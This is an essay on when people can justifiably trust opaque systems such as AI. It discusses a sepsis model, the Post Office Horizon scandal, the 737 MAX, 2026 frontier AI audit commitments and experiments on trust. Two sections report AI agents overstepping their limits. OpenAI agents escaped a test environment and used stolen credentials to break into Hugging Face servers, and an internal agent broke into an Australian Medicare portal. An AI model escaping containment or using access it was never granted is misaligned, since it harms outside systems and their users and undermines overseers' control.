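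Healthcare organisations were slow to stop using the first version after its poor results were published. More than 100 were still using it in August 2025. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested it in two Texas emergency departments that were using it in 2023, and found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes. All four health systems in the 2026 study had used the first version for live alerts until they switched to the second. The University of Michigan, whose own researchers had published the poor results, switched in late 2024.

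Academics did check the model independently, but only because they chose to, and only after patients had depended on it for years. Access was fairly good because hospitals hold their own patients' records. The Michigan researchers could therefore test the model without knowing how it worked, which is broadly consistent with London's argument about black-box medicine. Sanctions were weak, since customers could switch the model off but many didn't, though criticism may have pushed Epic to build the second version, which addressed the main complaints. Redress was weaker still, because a patient whose sepsis went unnoticed would probably never learn that a model had been used, and would find it hard to prove that a better one would have changed the outcome.

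The imaginary patient thought that a good hospital would not use a model that didn't work. Wong and colleagues report that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients, so a real patient who reasoned as she did would often be wrong to assume that the hospital had checked the model this way.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Fujitsu supplied the UK Post Office with accounting software called Horizon from 1999. The software was opaque to the sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran local branches and had to cover any shortfall, although it was not AI and an engineer with the code could in principle follow what it did. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded it back and prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in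 cases that involved Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of these cases.

The law made the software hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament dropped this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it was impractical. The courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A sub-postmaster could challenge this presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

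Most computer records are correct, but that isn't enough to justify the presumption, because prosecutors don't pick records at random. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts once a week and the software invents a shortfall in one balance out of every 10,000. The software is right 99.99% of the time, yet it creates about 62 false shortfalls a year. Since accusations start from shortfalls, a court needs to know what share of shortfalls come from software faults, and it can't work that out from the software's overall reliability alone.

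In 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser, deciding a claim by several hundred sub-postmasters, found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

All four conditions failed. The Post Office was the alleged victim of the thefts, and it also investigated and prosecuted them. In 2012 it hired independent accountants, Second Sight, who reported problems with the software the following year, but it ended their work in 2015. A checker whom the operator can dismiss is independent only while the operator tolerates the findings. Courts also lacked important information. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence had not told courts about faults he knew of. The people punished were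 the sub-postmasters, some of whom went to prison.

Redress took about twenty years. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice began gathering evidence on whether to change it.

Abolishing the presumption that computers work correctly would have a drawback, since a defendant could then make the prosecution prove that every till and phone network was reliable. A narrower reform would let prosecutors rely on the presumption only after disclosing the system's known faults and any independent reports on it. Courts could still trust computers they did not understand, but only when the defence had a fair chance to show that the trust was misplaced.

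### Aviation before and after the 737 MAX

Airline passengers can't inspect an aircraft or its software either, but aviation's safety record gives them good reason to trust it. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that passengers' worldwide risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

Better engineering explains much of this, but the rules helped engineers learn from failures. A manufacturer needs a regulator's certificate before an airliner can carry passengers. After a crash, investigators recover the flight recorders and publish what they find. In the United States, they work for a body separate from the regulator. Regulators can ground every aircraft of a type within hours. The Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty, lets the families of passengers killed on international flights recover damages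 up to a set limit without proving that the airline was at fault.

The Boeing 737 MAX was certified under the same system, but independence and access both failed. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development and later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about the change. As a result, the manuals did not mention MCAS, and airline pilots did not know about it.

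A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China and other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

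The system then did much of what it should have done earlier. The FAA kept the MAX on the ground for twenty months, and European and Canadian regulators reviewed the repairs themselves instead of accepting the FAA's word. Congress tightened the FAA's control over company employees who certify on its behalf. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, including $500 million for the families of the dead. These measures were not enough, however. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place.

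Barnett and Reig Torra's figure for 2018 to 2022 includes both MAX crashes, so the failure, though grave, did not make flying as dangerous as it had once been. Aviation differs from the sepsis model mainly because nobody can overlook a crashed airliner. Investigators examine almost every crash and are likely to notice if two share the same fault. A missed case of sepsis looks like an ordinary death from sepsis unless somebody goes back through the records. Rules borrowed from aviation would therefore be less effective for hospital models unless hospitals also had to look for failures.

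### Frontier AI in 2026

The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, come from a few companies that until recently did most of their own checking. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six of these companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI business.

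*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The controls should also stop models from breaking into other people's computer systems.

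The Accord gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed to some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each firm is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The agreed dates include no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then wait a long time for a report.

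The independence of these auditors is also uncertain. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune opinion piece, Desai (2026) points out that the Accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then pass them, or agree to a scope so narrow that the worst risks fall outside it. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound. Shapiro found the same problem in accounting, which has more rules to contain it.

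The Accord carries no sanctions. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likewise sums up its terms as "police yourselves". A defender could answer that the firms are due to have auditors three months after signing, while legislation takes years. Because the firms made their promises in public, breaking them would be embarrassing if somebody found out, but the Accord largely lets the companies decide what outsiders learn.

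Illinois has gone further than the Accord, which relies on developers' promises, by making independent audits a legal duty. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first US state to require large frontier developers to undergo such audits every year, but they don't begin until 2028. Some outside evaluators are already at work, but most independent checking of frontier developers is still only promised.

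### The dispute over METR

One of those evaluators is METR, an independent non-profit. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. METR saw much of what mattered about this serious failure and published a detailed report in late August.

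In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company had fired them for putting safety before its near-term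 interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely about safety.

OpenAI has not publicly explained which information the researchers allegedly mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to withhold information even from an evaluator it has invited in, such as keeping it from attackers. If the researchers ignored clear limits, dismissing them need not show hostility to outside checks, but if they are right, OpenAI has punished them for helping an outside evaluator do its work.

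Either way, the dispute shows that evaluators' access to frontier AI, though real in at least one important case, is not secure. METR was at OpenAI at the company's invitation, and it depended partly on what employees felt able to say. Employees deciding what to tell METR now know that three colleagues lost their jobs, but not exactly what those colleagues did wrong, so the safest course is to say less. A written agreement that set out in advance what evaluators may see and protected staff who answered their questions would help whichever account is true.

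### The Medicare portal

In the same year, OpenAI had to decide how quickly to tell a government that one of its agents had broken into a public system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament.

On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.

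OpenAI told the agency 83 days after the breach, and at least 29 days after its own staff had recorded it. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The Australian government was slow too. Nobody at Services Australia looked at the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

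To OpenAI's credit, it looked for incidents of this kind, found this one and reported it. A less careful developer might never have known. The company also said that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. But self-reporting offers little reassurance to anyone who wants an independent check, and only OpenAI was in a position to find the breach in its records. An auditor who tested only OpenAI's public models would have missed it. The auditor would have needed the logs of internal agents, and the Accord does not guarantee access to them.

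The sanctions so far have been political. The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and it has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million. But its definition of these incidents centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover a break-in like this one. Even if it did, a report to California would not in itself have warned Australia.

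The 2026 commitments neglect redress more than any other condition. None of the Accord's four layers addresses harm that a model does to people outside the companies. Those people would have to rely on ordinary law, as the sub-postmasters did, and would first have to learn that a model was involved. If the agent had reached patients' records, the patients could not have sought a remedy until OpenAI reported the breach, nearly three months after it happened.

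## Past experience as a reason for trust or distrust

Few patients will read an auditor's report or a court's judgment, but most can remember their past experiences with hospitals and machines. The doctor on the imaginary ward has used the model for eight months, and he used other alert systems earlier in his career. The patient has used neither, but the hospital looked after her well two years ago, and relatives and neighbours have told her how it looked after them. People can therefore draw on their own use of a model, their use of earlier models and similar technology, their dealings with the organisation behind it, and their community's experiences.

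Only the doctor's eight months of experience are direct evidence about the model. The rest of the evidence is about other things, and it supports trust in the model only if the model resembles them in the relevant ways.

### How trust carries over

*Trust transfer* happens when trust in one thing spreads to another that a person associates with it. A patient's trust in a hospital may spread to the computer that monitors her, and a driver who trusts one map application may trust a new one from the first journey. McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Trust in a specific technology*, argued that people's trust in a technology itself matters, as well as their trust in people and firms. If so, trust can pass from one device to another as well as from a firm to its products.

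Hoff and Bashir, who reviewed 127 experiments on automation, divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as workload and risk. Learned trust comes from experience and reflects both what people believe before they first use a system and what they find out by using it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 500 studies in 62 countries, which found that technological experience was among the most consistent predictors of trust in AI.

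People may also trust something new because nothing about it seems out of place. McKnight and others called this *situational normality*, which Kosonen, Blomqvist and Ellonen (2008), in *Trust and its Impersonal Nature*, define as the belief that things are customary and "in proper order". *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping* (2011) distinguishes it from familiarity, which comes from knowing a particular seller. A shopper can find a website normal on a first visit. But a fraudulent website can also look normal to its victim, and the consulting room of Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist, presumably did too.

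A hospital ward's normality is some evidence that it can be trusted, because obvious disorder would be a reason to worry. But it is weak evidence about a model, which can change completely while the ward, the staff and the screen stay the same. A patient who returns after two years to a ward that seems unchanged has no way of noticing that a computer now decides when the doctor comes.

### The argument from a good record

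The more serious argument from experience is inductive. If earlier systems worked well and the new system resembles them, the new one will probably work about as well. The strength of this argument depends on how close the resemblance is.

Suppose the hospital buys a second model, which turns doctors' dictated notes into text. The systems it used before made a serious error, such as a wrong dose, in 2 notes out of 100. The new model makes one in its first 10 notes. If a doctor thinks the new model is just like the old systems, he can pool the records, which gives 3 errors in 110 notes, or 2.7%. If he thinks the old record is much less informative, he might count each old note as a tenth of a note. The old record then amounts to 0.2 errors in 10 notes, and the total is 1.2 errors in 20 notes, or 6%. In general:

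estimated failure rate = (w × old failures + new failures) / (w × old uses + new uses)

where *w* is the weight he gives to the old record, from 0 to 1. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use a standard statistical model that works in the same way. It represents what a person believes beforehand as a number of imagined past successes and failures, and the larger that number is, the less a new result changes the belief.

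If the new model really does make errors in 10% of notes, the doctor's estimates might develop like this:

| Weight of the old record | After 10 notes, 1 error | After 100 notes, 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full (w = 1) | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| One tenth (w = 0.1) | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| None (w = 0) | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A doctor who gives the old record full weight will still have an estimate far from the true error rate after 100 notes. But ignoring the old record after only ten notes would be rash. A model with a 2% error rate has a 17% chance of making exactly one error in ten notes, and a model with a 10% error rate has a 39% chance, so a single error is only a little over twice as likely at the higher rate.

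The value of *w* is a judgment about how closely the new product resembles the old ones, so it can't be calculated. The doctor can see that they all carry the same maker's name, but not whether the maker trained them on similar recordings or whether they work in the same way. If the old systems matched sounds to words and the new one predicts plausible text, the new one may occasionally write a fluent sentence that nobody dictated. A hundred notes from the old systems wouldn't show how often that happens.

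People seem to consider how similar tasks are when they decide how much to trust a robot. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), seeing a robot succeed or fail at one task changed participants' trust in it for other tasks, and the change was larger for tasks of the same kind. But with AI, people may still infer too much about one ability from another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

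Biswas and colleagues tested this with 240 people who used one simulated assistant for three tasks in varying order. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. When participants' estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three or four points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider any such carry-over irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict, since a participant who didn't know that the experimenters had set each accuracy separately could reasonably suppose, though without much confidence, that a well-made assistant would do several things well.

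Bad experiences also carry over from one system to another. Across 13 studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found that people generalised more broadly from the failures of government algorithms than from human failures. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that people judge AI systems in general for one system's moral failures. Some of this generalisation is sensible, because a model that miscalculates a benefit has the same fault in every office that runs it, whereas a clerk who makes the same mistake may have competent colleagues. The inference is much weaker when the other model was built by a different developer from different data, and members of the public rarely know whether two offices use the same model.

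### When an update resets the record

An update can also make a doctor's knowledge of a model out of date, as Hatherley points out, because the new version may not resemble the old one. Suppose a doctor has checked 500 notes from the dictation model and found 10 serious errors, a rate of 2%. The developer then installs a new version without telling anyone, and its error rate is 10%. After 50 more notes the doctor has found 5 more errors, but his running total is 15 in 550, or only 2.7%. The more notes he checked before the update, the less the new errors raise his overall rate, so long experience with the old version can make the change harder to notice.

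Because he doesn't know the date of the update, he is counting the errors of two models as if they came from one. If he knew the date, he could look at the last 50 notes separately. Five errors in 50 notes would occur less than once in 200 times if the rate were still 2%, so he would have good reason to suspect the new version.

The old record can still count as evidence after an update. If the developer has changed only the screen layout, it counts in full. But the doctor needs the developer to tell him what changed, and often nobody does. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) note in *Beyond Abstract Compliance* that updates to systems built on large language models are less transparent than updates to ordinary software. They recommend that users should be able to return to the last stable version if an update makes the output worse. Returning to the old version would also give the doctor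 back the model that his 500 notes are good evidence about.

### How people respond to what they see

A purchaser who has read a model's test report and then watches the model at work has to reconcile the reported performance with the observed performance. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how people without training do this. Participants predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

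In the first experiment, with 1,994 participants, some learned that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in earlier tests, and others learned nothing about its accuracy. All of them saw the same predictions. Those given a high figure followed the model more often. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right in 80% of the first 20 cases. The stated figure still influenced them after that, but much less. Before the feedback it accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer when they disagreed with it, and afterwards for a little over 1%.

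Two further experiments varied the accuracy that participants observed. When the model had been right in only 55% of the first 20 cases, the accuracy they had been told, 60% or 90%, no longer made a detectable difference. In the last experiment, with 1,042 participants, people who had observed higher accuracy followed the model more, whatever figure they had been told. Participants told that the accuracy was 90% still trusted the model more than those told 50%.

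Whether participants were right to let 20 cases count for so much depends on how far the observed accuracy was from the stated accuracy. Yin and colleagues obtained the stated figures by testing models on 500 other people from the same kind of event. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right out of 20, so an observed accuracy of 80% is a poor reason to abandon a stated 90%. Pooling the two records would lower the estimate only to 89.6%. But the same model would get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 times. Someone who sees 55% accuracy should therefore conclude that the test figure doesn't apply to these cases and largely ignore it, as most participants seem to have done.

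A later study, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), also tested the effect of the model's expressed confidence. Stated and observed accuracy generally had more effect than confidence on whether people followed the model, especially once they had seen it perform. But misplaced confidence can still damage trust. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five answers with badly judged confidence had a lasting effect. When those answers were all about mathematics or all about trivia, participants afterwards trusted the system differently on the two subjects, so they did not lose trust in the whole system equally.

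### Aversion after errors

Experience can also lead people to abandon a model that is better than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants forecast either how well business students would do or how many airline passengers would depart from each American state. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. In every study the model was more accurate than people, whose errors were 15–29% larger on the student task and nearly twice as large on the airline task.

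Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. This held even among people who had seen the model beat the human forecaster, although in one study the difference for that group could have been due to chance. Seeing the human make larger errors did not make participants significantly less likely to bet on the human. Most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, so their choices did not depend only on how accurate they thought each was.

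These participants had better evidence than the patient will ever have, and many of them used it badly. This is a reason to doubt that experience reliably leads to calibrated trust, but it doesn't show that experience is bad evidence. Of the 741 participants who saw both forecasters perform, 83% saw the model do better, so most would have chosen it if they had compared the errors.

Later experiments suggest that the aversion is neither universal nor permanent. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that drivers in a simulated automated car lost some trust after a malfunction and regained it as the drive went on. Drivers who keep using a system can see it work again, whereas Dietvorst's participants had to make a single, final choice. The order of events may also matter. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) found that users who knew the subject were more forgiving of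 later errors if a system had started well, and could come to distrust it altogether if it had started badly. Some participants said their trust fell over time even though the system was becoming more accurate. The formula for pooling records gives early and late errors equal weight. Only a change such as an update would justify treating them differently, and then the later results should count for more.

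The evidence on generative AI suggests that people react too weakly to its errors, rather than too strongly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. It failed in one, three or five cases out of ten. Participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who didn't mind risk and expected the same success rate to continue would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Between one error and five, the average bid fell by 6 cents, while the expected reward fell by 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so the low bids may partly reflect doubts about themselves.

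Biswas and colleagues similarly found that participants changed their beliefs in the right direction after each success or failure, but only about half as far as they should have under the statistical model. At that rate, the doctor who should move from 2% to 6% after his first ten notes would reach only about 4%. This is consistent with Dietvorst and colleagues' findings, because a person can revise a belief too little and still refuse to bet on a machine they have seen make mistakes.

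Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but the difference was only about a cent and could have been chance. However, an abstract by other researchers, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), reports that people read too much into an AI's failures at tasks that humans find easy. AI models often fail at simple tasks and succeed at difficult ones, so experience of human ability is a poor guide to theirs. It would be fair to judge a human colleague by failures at easy tasks, since someone who can't add up is unlikely to be good at accounts.

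### Errors that come back and errors that don't

All these experiments depend on participants finding out when the model was wrong. Biswas and colleagues defend this design by pointing out that people can check AI output in many real uses, for instance by running the code it writes. In many other uses, people have no such way to check the output.

Navigation is a favourable case for relying on past experience. A driver whose map application sends her down a closed road knows it within minutes, and she may make hundreds of journeys a year. She still misses some errors. Dietvorst and colleagues imagine a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and learns only from a co-worker that the traffic was not so bad and the detour was a mistake. Experience of a map application is therefore good evidence that it gets people to the right place, but rather poor evidence that it finds the fastest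 route.

Past experience is a much worse guide in hiring. Suppose 100 people apply for jobs, 30 of them would do the work well, and a model selects 10, of whom 8 do well. The employer sees a success rate of 80%, but never sees the work of the other 22 good applicants, whom the model rejected. The employer would see the same success rate even if all 22 belonged to one ethnic group. Each rejected applicant sees only one decision and can learn almost nothing from it, because a good model would also have to reject most people. To find the mistaken rejections, the employer would have to hire some rejected applicants at random or learn how they did elsewhere.

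The ward lies between these cases because the doctor sees more of one kind of error than the other. Out of 1,000 patients on the general ward, the model raises 49 false alarms and misses 4 patients who deteriorate. The doctor walks to the bedside for nearly all of the false alarms, but he may never hear about the missed patients. His experience therefore makes the model look worse at raising alerts than at catching patients, while the employer's experience hides the main way a hiring model can do harm. More years of the same experience would not correct either impression. Before relying on experience, people need to ask which errors they would have learned about.

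### Whether experience is only informal testing

A defender of a performance-based account can say that experience is a poor form of testing. The doctor's eight months of experience are a trial with no written record and an unreliable measure of success. The account already accepts this trial as evidence where it is informative, and explains why the doctor should give it little weight where it isn't. Durán and Formanek allowed for such evidence when they counted the past success of similar methods among the sources of reliability.

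This is true of much of what people learn from using a model. Informal experience has some advantages over a developer's tests, because it comes from the ward where the model is used, the current patients and the people who will act on the alerts. A hospital that asked its doctors to record each alert and what followed would turn their experience into a decent local test.

But people also learn things that are hard to express as a success rate. Researchers followed financial advisers at a large European bank over a long period after it introduced a robo-adviser, an automated system that advised the same clients. The advisers could not see how it worked and worried that it might replace them. At first they avoided exposing themselves or their clients to it, then they used it with safeguards, and eventually they accepted the risk. They came to accept it by working out what the robo-adviser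 meant for their relations with clients and colleagues, and by changing those relations. An adviser could not have learned from its investment returns alone whether a client would still want to see her.

It is less clear whether this experience made the advisers' trust more justified. It did if they learned when to step in and which clients to keep for themselves. But they may merely have got used to the robo-adviser, in which case their acceptance is not evidence that it gives good advice.

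People also learn how an organisation behaves when something goes wrong. If a hospital once told the patient about a mistake before she discovered it, she has a reason to expect it to do so again. This matters in the case of the hidden fault, where the developer knew that the model missed patients on a particular medicine and kept quiet. A developer's conduct after an earlier fault might show that it would disclose one like this, which no number of correct alerts could show.

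Everett and colleagues distinguish *performance trust*, which concerns whether a system works, from *moral trust*, which concerns whether it is ethical and sincere. In one study they cite, performance was the better indicator of people's trust in Google Maps, while morality was the better indicator of their trust in autonomous killer drones. Even a drone that hits every target gives the people in its path no reason to trust it.

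### Distrust with good reason

If past experience can justify trust in AI, it can also justify distrust, which research often treats as an obstacle to adoption. Drawing on critical work in AI ethics, Amugongo and colleagues argue that people who have experienced surveillance, discrimination or exclusion may rationally distrust even AI systems that comply with every formal principle. *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 300 papers, also lists surveillance and manipulation among the sources of distrust.

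One reason is that an average can hide a group's experience. Suppose that 10 of the 100 notes transcribed by the hospital's earlier systems came from doctors who had learned English as adults, and that both serious errors were in those notes. The hospital's managers remember a failure rate of 2%, but the rate was 2 in 10 for these doctors and zero for everyone else. Two errors are too few to be conclusive, but these doctors could reasonably expect trouble from the new model. Like the managers, they would be reasoning from the part of the record that concerns them.

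The same can happen to patients. Pulse oximeters, fingertip clips that measure blood oxygen, can overestimate oxygen levels in people with dark skin. The hospital's model uses these readings, so the error could cause it to miss an alert. A Black patient may have heard from relatives that hospital staff took the oximeter's reading more seriously than their breathlessness. That would give her a reason to doubt the new model, and the average test score would not remove it. If the hospital had results for patients like her, it could use them to address her doubt.

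Like the argument for trust, this argument assumes that the present resembles the past. If the hospital has replaced the sensors, published separate results for different groups and dismissed the managers who ignored complaints, the old record should count for less. A patient who still gives it full weight makes the same mistake as the doctor who treats two different dictation systems as one. But the hospital has to show her that something has changed, because she can't find out for herself, and people who have concealed harm before have usually offered assurances too.

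Distrust can also outlast its reasons, because people who avoid a system don't see it improve. Trust can do the same when people stop checking whether the system has become worse. Both groups therefore need evidence from people who are still using and checking it.

People can also distrust a system for reasons unrelated to errors, because they doubt the purposes of those who run it. If the police have used cameras to follow people from one neighbourhood to their place of worship, more accurate face recognition would make things worse for those people, and an accuracy figure would not answer their complaint. The relevant evidence is what the police have done with such systems before and what now prevents them from doing it again. Defenders of a performance-based account can fairly reply that they never claimed it settles whether anyone should use a system, but they then concede that good performance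 is not enough to deserve the trust of the people a system is used on.

### Trust built by long collaboration

If past treatment can destroy trust, better treatment over a long time might build it. Amugongo and colleagues draw on *Ubuntu* to develop this idea. *Ubuntu* is an African philosophy which holds that people become persons through their relationships with others, and that moral value lies in mutual care and the community's flourishing. They contrast it with frameworks, such as the European Union's, that treat trustworthiness as something engineers can build into a system and auditors can certify. In their view, trust grows from personal knowledge, reputation in the community and shared experience, and lasts because people repair the relationship when one side falls short.

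They propose four principles: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and *design publicity*, which means telling people openly how and why developers designed a system as they did. Their main example is a model that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics. Patients, doctors and pharmacists would help decide what the model is for before anyone builds it. Communities would have a say in which data it uses. The same people would agree on how to judge it, for instance by whether it reduces unnecessary prescriptions without delaying treatment. Once it was in use, a committee representing all of them would review its performance and deal with failures.

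Amugongo and colleagues draw on the philosopher Cornelius Ewuoso, who argues that an opaque model creates three gaps when used in a clinic. The patient and doctor lack information about how the model reached its result, it is unclear who is accountable for a mistake, and the patient cannot make a properly informed decision. Ewuoso thinks explanations are necessary but not sufficient to close these gaps, because a patient's decision may also depend on family roles or religion. A model could accurately recommend the treatment with the best average outcome without accounting for what matters most to the patient and her relatives.

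This account takes in something that reputation and certificates leave out. People who have helped choose a model's purpose, and have seen the developers respond to their complaints, have evidence about those developers that no outsider could give them. But such trust takes years to earn, so the account is hard to apply to a model that a distant company releases in a hundred countries on the same day. The antibiotic model is a scenario, so it illustrates how such a collaboration might run but is not evidence that it would produce a better model or better-placed trust. Amugongo and colleagues want developers to involve everyone with a stake, but communities disagree among themselves, and the people who attend workshops may not speak for the rest.

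The most obvious objection is that a community can have good relations with developers and still end up with a bad model. The developers might work honestly with the community for five years and earn its affection and respect, while the model they build together recommends the wrong antibiotic for one patient in ten. Affection could even make matters worse if it made people reluctant to doubt the developers' work.

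Amugongo and colleagues could reply that, in a good relationship of the kind they describe, a pharmacist who noticed odd recommendations would know whom to tell, the committee would investigate, and the developers would return to an earlier version, so the fault would not last long. But this reply works only if somebody compares the recommendations with patients' outcomes. Without that comparison, even a warm relationship would not protect people from a fault they could not see.

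A better reply is that measurement also depends on the relationship. Someone has to decide whether a delayed treatment is worse than an unnecessary prescription, and whether an error rate is acceptable when most of the errors fall on one group. A developer who decides alone may measure the wrong thing, even if the measurement is precise. People who have worked with the developers for years can therefore have good reason to trust that the tests measure what matters to them and that someone will act on a bad result, but they still need the results before they trust the model's advice about antibiotics.

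## Dependence as a reason for trust

The patient on the imaginary ward has no history with the model's developers, and nobody asked her what the model should be for. But she does depend on it. She is asleep, the hospital has cut the number of night-time checks because it has the model, and she can't ask for a ward without it. Many people think that this kind of dependence has something to do with trust, but they may have any of three claims in mind:

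- The *causal claim* is that depending on something tends to make people trust it.
- The *unavoidability claim* is that people who depend on something they can't check have no alternative to trusting it.
- The *justification claim* is that depending on something gives people a good reason to trust it.

These three claims are easy to confuse. Somebody who says "we all have to trust these systems now" could mean any of them. A prisoner may come to trust a guard because she needs him to bring her food, and may be unable to help it, without having any good reason to trust him. A relational account needs the justification claim, which the other two do not establish.

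### How dependence can produce trust

Most theories of trust start from separate individuals who assess one another and create trust if the assessment goes well. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls this the *contractarian-individualist* approach. He contrasts it with a *phenomenological-social* approach, which starts from people's experience of already living among others. On this approach, trust is part of their relationships before anyone makes an assessment. A small child, for example, trusts her parents without reviewing their record. Adults have more choice, but Coeckelbergh thinks that they also often can't help trusting or distrusting, even when they have good reasons to do the opposite.

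Coeckelbergh doubts that people usually have enough control to choose their relationships. An individualist can try to reconcile the two approaches by saying that people trust by default and start to assess only when something goes wrong. Coeckelbergh replies that a default is a setting somebody could change, so the individualist still assumes that people choose their relationships and could choose differently.

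Coeckelbergh extends the argument to machines. He argues that people's lives are so bound up with technology that they already trust much of it by the time they ask whether they should, and that their trust in a new device grows as they learn to use it. This is the strongest argument for the causal claim, and it is plausible on the ward, where a nurse who has planned her rounds around the monitor for six months would have to make an effort to doubt it.

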